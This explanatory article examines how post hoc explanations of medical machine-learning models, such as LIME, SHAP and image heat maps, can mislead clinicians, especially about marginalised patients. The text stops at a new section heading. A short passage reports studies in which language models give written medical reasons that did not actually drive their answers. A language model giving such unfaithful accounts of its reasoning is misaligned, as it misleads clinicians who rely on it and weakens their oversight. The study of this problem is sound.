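# Post hoc explanations of machine learning outputs and the risks they pose to marginalised patients

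## What is a post hoc explanation, and why is one offered in medicine?

A post hoc explanation is an account of why a machine learning model gave a particular output, or of how the model behaves in general. It comes from a separate method or from text the model itself writes, rather than from rules a person could read in the model. In hospitals, these explanations mostly appear as a list of "reasons" beside a risk score or as coloured patches over a scan. Medicine uses them because many of its models are too complex for anyone to follow. An explanation can convince a clinician or patient even if it misdescribes what the model did, and patients whom medicine already serves badly may be the most exposed to that error.

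Sepsis alerts are an ordinary example. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment matters. An emergency physician opens a patient's record and finds an alert from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the system, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news brief from the infectious-disease research centre CIDRAP. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews about TREWS with 20 clinicians at a 285-bed hospital. The alert page there listed the measurements in the model with the patient's values and starred the most important ones. The physician then had to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert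 or put it on hold.

If the stars sit beside a fast breathing rate and a low blood pressure, the physician will naturally infer that the model raised the alarm because of those two signs, and that the alarm is justified if the signs are present at the bedside.

A star had a narrower meaning. The developers took one measurement at a time, replaced the patient's value with the population average and measured how much the predicted risk changed. They starred the measurements that changed it most. So a star beside blood pressure meant that an average blood pressure, with everything else unchanged, would have given a noticeably different predicted risk. The stars did not show how the measurements worked together. If two measurements carry much the same information, replacing either one alone may barely change the predicted risk, and then neither gets a star even if the pair matters a great deal.

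### Black boxes and interpretable models

A model here is a mathematical function that takes facts about a patient (the inputs, or features) and returns an output, such as a probability of sepsis. During training, an algorithm works through past cases for which the right answer, called the label, is already recorded, and adjusts the function's internal settings to bring its outputs close to the labels. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues (2024), in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, trained a model called the Sepsis ImmunoScore on 2,366 patient encounters. Its 22 inputs include age, blood pressure and procalcitonin, a blood marker of infection. The label was whether the patient met the standard definition of sepsis within 24 hours.

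The ImmunoScore is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each one a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Anyone can read a single short tree, but a whole forest is too much to hold in mind. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) counts random forests among the black boxes, along with deep neural networks, whose parameters often run into the millions. A black box is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow, usually because it is too complex. A simple formula is also a black box to the hospital that buys it if the vendor refuses to disclose it.

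An interpretable model is simple enough that its own rules or weights are the explanation. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* gives decision trees and logistic regression (in essence a weighted sum of the inputs) as the standard examples. Bedside scores are simpler still. The qSOFA score flags a patient who meets at least two of three criteria for consciousness, breathing rate and blood pressure, and a nurse can work it out without a computer.

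The usual reason for choosing a black box over a simple score is accuracy. Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, compared the black-box ImmunoScore with qSOFA on 6,027 patients. They measured AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. The ImmunoScore reached 0.82 and qSOFA 0.67, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the ImmunoScore, and a model with 22 inputs was always likely to beat one with three. The comparison doesn't show whether an interpretable model with the same 22 inputs would have come close.

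### The kinds of explanation

Suppose a black-box model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 40%, when its average estimate across patients is 15%. The 40% estimate can be explained in several quite different ways.

A *feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to the output. It might assign 12 of the 25 extra percentage points to lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), 9 to breathing rate and 6 to blood pressure, and subtract 2 for the patient's age. SHAP, the best-known method, produces attributions of this form.

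When the input is an image, the attribution is usually a *heat map*, also called a saliency map, which colours each region by its importance for the output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) treats the heat map over a radiology image as the typical medical explanation.

A *surrogate model* is a simple model trained to imitate the black box, so that people can read the simple one instead. It may cover all patients or only cases similar to the one in question. The method LIME is of the second kind. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, a review of models that suggest doses of a blood thinner, describes it as building a simpler model that approximates the complex one for a single patient. A surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely its outputs match those of the black box. High fidelity offers some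 reassurance, but two models can agree on nearly every patient and still compute their outputs in different ways.

A *counterfactual explanation* names the smallest change that would have altered the decision. For example, there would have been no alert if the lactate had been 1.9 instead of 4.1. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, warns that an explanation may be of no clinical use if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive modification. It also treats a model's skill at counterfactuals as separate from whether the stated facts support its current answer, since a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

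*Written reasons* are the newest kind. A language model, the sort of system behind today's chatbots, can produce a diagnosis with a paragraph arguing for it, or with a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before or with the answer. Unlike the other kinds, written reasons involve no outside method that inspects the model. The model generates both the answer and the reasons, and the reasons can sound right whether or not they influenced the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that people may over-rely on such reasoning, meaning that they follow it even when it is incorrect.

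All of these can explain a single output, which researchers call a local explanation, and some can also describe a model as a whole, which they call a global one. For example, the most influential inputs to the ImmunoScore across its training patients were procalcitonin, breathing rate and systolic blood pressure, while heart rate came third from the bottom. This global explanation does not show a clinician how much heart rate counted in a particular patient's score. Yet researchers mostly provide global explanations. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of sepsis models, found explanations in 64 studies and judged that most of them described the model's general behaviour and were not tools for decisions about one patient.

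### Faithful, plausible, accurate, justified

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what influenced the model's output, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies to medicine with little change.

An explanation can be faithful to the model but implausible to a radiologist, or the reverse. *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from CHAI, a British research hub on AI in health care, describes a model that detects a type of brain cancer and a tool called ReX, which marks a part of the image that is enough to produce the model's classification. The model classified two scans correctly, but ReX marked the tumour on one and the patient's eyeball on the other. If ReX worked correctly, the second mark is faithful but implausible, since no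 radiologist would accept an eyeball as a sign of brain cancer. If another tool had marked the tumour on that same scan, the radiologist would have accepted the explanation even though it was false.

The eyeball is an example of a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. Shortcuts are common in brain imaging, so developers now often remove eyes and skulls from the images before training. An explanation that looks absurd can therefore be useful, because people can see from it that something is wrong. An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. Because the explanation is plausible, the judge has no reason to look further.

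Plausibility is also much easier to measure than faithfulness, because researchers can ask people. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that plausibility depends on the user's knowledge and biases, and that user studies can assess it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

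In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 30 clinicians the results of a sepsis test with and without SHAP scores. The clinicians read the scores correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, said in all 240 that the scores helped them understand how the algorithm got its result, and unanimously preferred the display with the scores. This is strong evidence that clinicians can read SHAP scores and like having them, but their approval cannot show whether the scores were true of the model. In interviews with cardiovascular staff for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, one clinician approved of a SHAP chart because it "matches what I would have guessed at first glance", a reason that would have applied equally to a chart that matched the guess but misreported the model.

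A model can give a correct answer with a false explanation, and a hospital that checked only whether answers were correct would miss this. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested language models on clinical questions and checked which of the medical concepts in their stated reasons had affected the answer. Of 156 symptoms that the models gave as reasons, 19.2% had affected the answer. In one case, the stated reasons included the mother's substance use, which had not affected the answer, while the patient's heart defects had.

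Even a true explanation of an output does not show that anyone should act on it. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, recall a well-known model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for the population as a whole, although clinicians knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma. The explanation "asthma lowers risk" would have described the model accurately, but a doctor who relied on it to send an asthmatic patient home would have made a serious mistake. It takes medical knowledge and testing to find out whether a model has learned something true about patients.

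### What explanations are supposed to do in medicine

People most often say that explanations are meant to build trust. A clinician responsible for a decision wants a reason to rely on the model's output, and an explanation seems to provide one. The stated aim is for clinicians to trust the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Theunissen and Browning point out that an explanation poorly suited to its reader can undermine this aim, because a confusing explanation may lead a user to distrust a correct result, and a clear explanation of an incorrect result may create unwarranted trust.

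Clinicians' trust may not come from explanations. Henry and colleagues expected the hidden workings of TREWS to put clinicians off, but found that they did not. Some clinicians wrongly believed that the system checked values against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's older alert had done, and they had little time to explore which measurements had mattered. They came to trust the system by watching how it performed over many patients, and through colleagues' endorsements and published studies. The study involved only 20 people at one hospital, and the tool was unusually well received, so the finding may not apply widely.

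Explanations are also supposed to help people catch errors and bias. Hatherley and colleagues draw on the philosopher Maya Krishnan for the worry that a clinician who cannot follow a model's reasoning cannot tell whether bias has compromised its output. A risk score may depend on a *proxy*, an input such as postcode that indirectly carries information about race, sex or income. Someone can object to the use of postcode if a faithful explanation lists it. But if the explanation is unfaithful and omits it, a clinician who checks for bias will find none and stop looking, which is arguably worse than not checking at all.

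Krishnan is also concerned with disagreement between physician and model. Suppose the model indicates sepsis and the physician doubts it. If an explanation attributes the score to a fast heart rate, the physician can consider whether the patient was simply in pain when the nurse took the reading. That would be a good reason to overrule the alert, provided the heart rate really drove the score. If it didn't, the physician may have dismissed a sound warning for an irrelevant reason.

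Patients also have to consent to treatment, and may want to know where a diagnosis came from. People disagree about how much explanation patients need in order to consent. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable at all, and found no consensus and no trend over time. Some of the papers argue that doctors already prescribe metformin and many antidepressants without fully knowing how they work, and that patients need to understand the likely benefit and harm.

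Trust is the only one of these purposes that plausibility alone can serve, and then only partly. Catching bias, settling a disagreement and telling a patient the truth all depend on faithfulness. Critics such as Cynthia Rudin and Boris Babic doubt that an approximation of a black box can be faithful, while Hatherley and colleagues argue that an approximation can still be useful.

### Who counts as marginalised

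Marginalised patients belong to groups that have less power, receive poorer care or appear less often in medical data than others, for example because of race, poverty, disability, sex or migration. These disadvantages often overlap, but not always. Women made up 49.5% of the patients on whom Bhargava and colleagues trained the ImmunoScore, so they were well represented in the data, but that figure does not measure the quality of their care.

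The term also depends on the setting. A doctor with some authority at home may move abroad and become a patient who cannot follow the consultation. Something similar happens when a model moves between hospitals. The ImmunoScore's training patients came from three hospital sites in Illinois and Missouri. Of these patients, 82.5% were White, 13.3% were Black and 12 people out of 2,366 were Asian. Bhargava and colleagues then tested the model at hospitals in Boston, Chicago and Royal Oak, Michigan, where 22.1% of the patients were Black. The share recorded as Hispanic or Latino was 1.1% in the training group and 13.8% in the test group. A hospital can therefore regularly treat patients from a group that is almost absent from the model's training data. Sometimes the group's share of that data is uncertain because records are incomplete. The records did not give an ethnicity for 615 of the training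 patients, about a quarter.

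## How do LIME and SHAP explain a prediction, and where do they go wrong?

For risk scores computed from tables of patient data, the usual explanation methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In their general form, neither needs access to the model's internal workings. Both run altered versions of a patient's record through the model, measure how the output changes and use those changes to give each input a score. Much of what goes wrong comes from how they alter the record, and much of the rest comes from readers misinterpreting the scores.

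### LIME fits a straight line near one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply for patients very similar to the one in question. LIME works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the patient's record, changing some values at random and leaving the others alone. A typical number is 5,000.
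2. Run every copy through the black-box model and store the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the real patient. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the patient and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted copies. A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. LIME allows it only a few inputs, so that a person can read it.
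5. Report the coefficients as the explanation.

LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the black box, L is the squared difference between the outputs of f and g, weighted by π, and Ω penalises complexity. In one illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what they know about flu.

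LIME's coefficients describe a linear approximation of the model's behaviour for cases similar to the patient's. They don't add up to the predicted risk, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, points out that this makes it hard to check whether the explanation leaves anything out.

### SHAP divides up the difference from the average

SHAP scores do add up to the difference between the patient's output and the average output. In the earlier sepsis example, that was the 25 percentage points between 40% and 15%. The method borrows from a 1953 result in game theory by Lloyd Shapley, who asked how to divide a team's winnings fairly when the players contribute in combination. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the inputs as the players and the difference in output as the winnings.

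The Shapley value of input i, out of n inputs, is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. If the patient's inputs are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the change in expected output when input i is revealed, averaged over every possible order. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

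Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only this one meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. SHAP's reputation rests largely on this proof. But the proof assumes v is given, and someone has to decide how to calculate it.

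One practical difficulty is that a model with 22 inputs, like the Sepsis ImmunoScore, has more than four million possible sets of them. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, tries a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, with the weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values. TreeSHAP, a version for models made of decision trees, calculates the values without sampling the sets.

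Most models also can't run with blanks in the record, so SHAP fills the unknown inputs with values from other patients and averages the outputs. Those values can come from all patients, or only from patients who match this one on the known inputs. Lundberg and Lee defined v using only the matching patients, but because that is hard to calculate, they approximated it by drawing from all patients. The approximation gives the same answer if the inputs are independent of one another, which they rarely are in medical records.

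### A worked example with two correlated inputs

Suppose a model's output is f = x1, where x1 is 1 if the patient lives in a poor postcode and 0 otherwise. The patient's record also contains x2, which the model does not use and which is 1 if the patient has made few past visits and 0 otherwise. In these data, x1 and x2 are always equal, and each is 1 for half the patients. The example is adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), with medical labels added.

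Take a patient with x1 = x2 = 1. The output is 1 and the average is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide. The expected output v depends on which inputs are known and on how SHAP fills in the others:

| Known inputs | Fill in from all patients | Fill in from matching patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode only | 1 | 1 |
| Past visits only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where past visits are known and postcode is not. Half of all patients live in a poor postcode, so filling in the postcode from everyone gives 0.5. Filling it in from matching patients gives 1, because every patient with few past visits lives in a poor postcode.

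The two inputs can be revealed in either order. If postcode comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 and past visits adds nothing, with either method. If past visits comes first, the independent method fills in postcode from all patients, so past visits adds nothing and postcode then adds 0.5. The conditional method fills in postcode from matching patients, so past visits adds 0.5 and postcode then adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives postcode 0.5 and past visits 0 by the independent method, and 0.25 each by the conditional method. The conditional method therefore gives half the credit to past visits, which the model doesn't use.

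A clinician who saw 0.25 and 0.25 would conclude that the model uses past visits. Suppose the patient explains that she has been attending a clinic whose records never reached this hospital. The clinician might correct the visit count and expect the score to fall, but it would not change. The clinician would also think that postcode matters half as much as it does, which is a bad mistake when checking whether a model depends on poverty.

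The scores of 0.5 and 0 describe the model correctly, but a reader could wrongly conclude from the zero that having few past visits is harmless. A poor postcode may predict illness in these data because people who live there see doctors less often.

### Why both versions have defenders

Janzing and colleagues argue for the independent version because a program's inputs cause its output in a technical sense, whatever causes what in the patient's body. To find out what one input does, you set it by hand and let the others vary as they normally would, which breaks the link between postcode and past visits. On this view, the shortcut in the SHAP software was correct, and attempts to improve it by matching patients more accurately are a mistake.

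Defenders of the conditional version object that the independent version creates combinations no patient in the data has, such as a wealthy postcode with few past visits. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites an argument by Aas and colleagues that independent replacement may give incorrect explanations when inputs are highly correlated.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the independent and conditional versions suit different jobs. Using loan data, they changed hypothetical applicants' highest-scoring inputs to average values. The model's predicted risk of default fell much further when they chose those inputs using the independent scores. They then used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional scores identified more of the 40, because they spread credit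 across genes that carry the same information.

In a third test, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. The conditional method gave credit to body mass index, even though the model did not use it as an input. They suggest that if a developer removes a sensitive input and the model still depends on it through correlated ones, conditional scores could help to expose the dependence, although simpler checks of correlation also exist.

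So the conditional version can suit a biologist, and perhaps an auditor. A clinician or patient who asks why this model gave this score needs the independent version, and Chen and colleagues agree that being true to the model is best for most explanations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. Readers cannot tell which version a chart shows if it is labelled only "SHAP".

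Conditional scores can also be the same for different models, so these explanations can't tell them apart. A model that read only past visits would give the same output for every patient in the example, and the same scores of 0.25 and 0.25. The two models' outputs would differ once the hospital saw someone who didn't fit the old pattern, such as a recent migrant with few past visits who lodges in a wealthy district.

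Checking that the attributions add up to the model's score wouldn't show which input the model used either. In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) tested explanation methods on four public health datasets. TreeSHAP reproduced the random forest's score exactly, while LIME was less faithful by their measure. Exact reproduction is an advantage, but in the example, 0.5 plus 0 and 0.25 plus 0.25 both reproduce the score exactly, and only one of them identifies the input the model used.

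### Impossible patients, curves and short lists

Independent replacement did no harm in the example because the model ignored past visits. A more flexible model may produce strange outputs for the artificial records. If SHAP or LIME changes age without changing anything else, it can produce a four-year-old who has smoked for forty years. The training data contained no such patient, so they did not determine what the model should output for one. The explanation then depends partly on outputs that no real patient will receive. A developer could also exploit these records to conceal a model's use of race or sex.

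In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept such problems but reply that every technology can fail, and that a method can remain useful if people know how it fails and how to counter those failures. For SHAP, they repeat a recommendation to leave unrealistic records out of the approximate calculation. This is sensible, but using only realistic combinations moves SHAP towards the conditional version, which can give credit to inputs that the model doesn't use. When inputs are strongly correlated, a hospital has to choose between risking this error and risking the errors that unrealistic records cause.

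LIME can also miss a feature whose effect on the score is curved. Suppose a sepsis model gives its lowest risk score at 37°C and high scores to patients who are feverish or unusually cold. For a patient at 37°C, a line fitted through copies with higher and lower temperatures will be almost flat. Temperature will get a coefficient near zero and probably drop out of the explanation, although a change in either direction would raise the score. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model curves sharply even close to the patient. They suggested measuring how well the line fits and showing the result to the user. The fit may also be worse for some groups than for others, as Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) found in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*.

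LIME generates its altered copies at random, so running it twice on the same patient can produce two different lists. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weights made the method fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) later traced some of the uncertainty in LIME's explanations to the sampling. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review of prediction models in anaesthesia, this instability limits LIME's use in high-stakes decisions and may partly explain why SHAP is more popular in that field.

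SHAP's explanations can also be unstable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored the stability of several methods' explanations of a neural network on bank and credit data. LIME and SHAP both scored below 0.50, the paper's threshold for high instability. Those results may not apply to medical records or to TreeSHAP.

A short list of inputs can mislead even when every score is correct. LIME keeps only a few inputs by design, and SHAP charts often show only the largest scores. If lactate adds 8 percentage points to a patient's predicted risk, and ten facts about insurance, housing and missed appointments add 1 point each, those ten facts together matter more than lactate. But a list of the top three inputs could leave them all out. A clinician would then see a purely medical explanation of a prediction that depended more on the patient's circumstances.

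### The same data can produce a different explanation

Some instability comes from the model rather than the explanation method. In the postcode example, two training runs might produce equally accurate models, one that uses postcode and one that uses past visits. A faithful explanation of one model would look wrong for the other.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can at once be faithful to the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. If two good models rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders, any fixed ranking of that pair is wrong about one of the models. Caraker and colleagues found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the SHAP scores and report ties between inputs that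 can stand in for each other. The resulting ranking is more stable, but it describes a group of models rather than the single model that produced the patient's score.

LIME and SHAP explanations can also depend on how common the disease is in the training data. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, used British primary-care records to train three types of model to predict lung cancer. Each training set contained 13,460 people, but the share with cancer ranged from half down to 0.6%, or 82 people. For 100 patients, they compared the ten most important inputs with those from a model trained on the half-and-half set. Both LIME and SHAP explanations changed significantly.

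The explanation methods may not be to blame for this, because different training data produce different models, and faithful explanations of different models should differ. Some of the models also became less accurate as cancer cases grew scarce. Still, developers routinely adjust the balance of cases in their data, often for purely technical reasons, and the audit found that this can change the explanation a clinician later sees for the same patient.

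### Methods disagree about the same prediction

Two methods can give different explanations for the same model and patient. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists from technology and finance companies, and 21 of them had often run into such conflicts. Explanations counted as conflicting if their top inputs differed, if the order of those inputs differed, or if an input raised the output in one explanation and lowered it in the other.

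Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on non-medical data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and everyday images. For a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced rankings that ran in opposite directions for multiple defendants. The lists of top inputs agreed somewhat better, but this means little because any two lists of five inputs out of seven share at least three. For news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.

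When a separate group of users had to choose between conflicting explanations, in 86% of their answers they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

Two explanations can disagree without either being false. Suppose a model adds half a percentage point of risk for each extra heartbeat per minute, and a patient's heart rate is exactly average. SHAP scores how far the patient's heart rate moves the predicted risk from the average, so it gives heart rate a 0. A line fitted near the patient has a slope of 0.5, which is how much the predicted risk would rise with each extra beat per minute. Both numbers are correct, but a clinician who sees only "heart rate: 0" or "heart rate: 0.5" can't tell which of the two effects the number describes.

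Evidence from health data is mixed on how well LIME and SHAP agree. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, a study of 353,680 records, compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one input between patients and measures how much accuracy falls. The correlation between any two of these methods was at most 0.11. Qureshi and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP agreed better than the other pairs of methods they tested, though the margin varied between datasets. A hospital can't assume that its own model will match either result.

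*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People often use SHAP to judge whether a model's output would go up or down if an input were a little higher. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that one cannot, in general, infer this from SHAP scores.

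Two models can give an input the same SHAP score even if they respond to changes in it in opposite ways. Suppose two models estimate sepsis risk from lactate alone, and both estimate 40% for a particular patient and 15% on average. SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the patient's estimate and the average, so lactate, the only input, gets 25 percentage points in both models. Yet near this patient's lactate level, one model's estimate could rise with lactate while the other's falls. The scores match because SHAP compares the patient's estimate with the average, which depends on the model's estimates for patients who may be nothing like this one.

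The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It applies to any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and the average output. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.

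There are also two assumptions about the setting. The input must be able to vary continuously around the patient's value, and the comparison data must include some values outside that neighbourhood. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way further off, and ordinary neural networks qualify. Bilodeau and colleagues then show that any rule for reading the scores satisfies

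specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule is guaranteed to detect a falling model 80% of the time, its guaranteed rate of recognising a rising one is at most 20%, which is no better than random guessing.

The theorem limits what SHAP can guarantee, but it doesn't imply that SHAP misleads for every model. It doesn't apply to linear models, for example, because their SHAP scores reveal their behaviour. To test whether SHAP does better in practice than in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, none of them clinical. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to chance on the images.

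The result matters for medicine because researchers do read scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial, a conclusion those values do not justify.

Running the model again with a changed input answers the question better. If a clinician wants to know how a slightly lower lactate would change the score, the software can lower the lactate value and report the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough repeated runs can settle whether a model is sensitive to an input. Their example of ten pixels in a watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs, but checking one input for one patient takes far fewer.

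### A contribution to the score is not a cause of the illness

Even a perfect account of how the score would change leaves open what would happen to the patient. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, illustrate this with a simulated disease, so that they know the true causes. In their simulation:

- Smoking causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease.
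- Older age causes kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely.
- Diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin. Insulin has no effect on the kidneys.

They trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, using smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin prescription as inputs. Diabetes was not recorded. The model predicted well, with an AUC of 0.80 on new patients. They then calculated SHAP values for everyone in the training data.

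Smoking ranked last in importance. It causes kidney disease in the simulation, but it adds little information once the model has the patient's blood pressure. A reader might wrongly conclude that giving up smoking is pointless.

Older patients got lower predicted risks, the opposite of what would be expected. This happens because the data include only people in hospital. Older people are admitted for many reasons, whereas a younger person who has been admitted is more likely to have kidney disease. The pattern therefore holds among hospital patients but not in the population as a whole.

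Insulin ranked first in the chart only because it was a proxy for the missing diagnosis of diabetes. A clinician who took the chart as advice and stopped the insulin would not help the patient's kidneys and could do serious harm.

Carriero and colleagues do not present these as errors in SHAP, which described the model's patterns reasonably well. They stress that an interpretable model would invite the same misreading because it learns from the same correlations. Cinà and colleagues, who defend explanations of models, agree that such an explanation has causal meaning only if the model is causal.

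The wording of an explanation can lead readers to mistake a change in the model's output for a change in the patient's risk. In a small study in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". They rated this type of explanation 4.2 out of 5, and one comment praised its "actionable guidance for patient counseling". A prediction model can support the claim that its own output would fall by 15%, but clinical trials or careful causal studies are needed to establish whether the patient's risk would fall.

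The reversed effect of age has a parallel for marginalised patients, because access to hospital is unequal. If uninsured people reach hospital only when very ill, a model trained on admitted patients may learn that being uninsured goes with severe disease. An explanation could then faithfully list "uninsured" among the reasons for a high score. A clinician could take this as a fact about the patient's body or habits, when it reflects how long the patient had to wait for care. Carriero and colleagues did not simulate this case, but the selection works in much the same way.

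## Do heat maps on medical images show what the model used?

SHAP can list the most important inputs to a sepsis score, but a similar list would be useless for an X-ray, because the inputs are pixels. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 50,176 of them, and the score of a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Explanations of images are therefore usually heat maps. A radiologist who sees a bright patch at the base of the left lung will probably conclude that the model found disease there. That conclusion is right only if the model used that part of the image and did so because of the disease. A heat map can be wrong about whether the model used that part, and it cannot show whether disease was the reason.

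### How software computes a heat map

Many models that classify medical images are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters across the image. Filters in the early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, later layers combine those responses, and the last step turns them into a score for each diagnosis.

The simplest heat map is the gradient of that score:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image and S is the score for one diagnosis, such as pneumonia. For each pixel, the gradient is the rate at which S would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Developers often draw only the size of the gradient and drop its sign. A pixel that would raise the pneumonia score if brightened then gets the same colour as one that would lower it by the same amount. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*, a review of medical imaging, lists as one limitation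 of these maps that they do not distinguish pixels that support a diagnosis from pixels that contradict it.

Grad-CAM, another common method, starts from the last convolutional layer. By that stage each filter has produced a small grid of responses, called a feature map. Grad-CAM works as follows:

1. For each feature map A^k, average the gradient of the score over all Z positions in the grid. This gives the map a weight, α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij.
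2. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
3. Set every negative total to zero.
4. Stretch the grid over the original image and colour it.

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −1. At one position their responses are 4 and 1, so the total is 2 − 1 = 1 and the position is bright. At another position the responses are 2 and 3, so the total is 1 − 3 = −2, which the method sets to zero. A reader would assume the model ignored the second position, but it counted against the diagnosis. The grid is also coarse. DenseNet121, a network common in chest X-ray research, produces a 7 by 7 grid from an image 224 pixels wide, so each square covers 32 by 32 pixels.

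Neither method shows which property of a highlighted region mattered to the model. A patch at the base of the lung could be highlighted because of fluid, a tube, the sharpness of an edge or the exposure of the film. Hatherley and colleagues quote Cynthia Rudin's complaint that heat maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking", and a map may get even that location wrong.

### Some heat maps barely depend on the model

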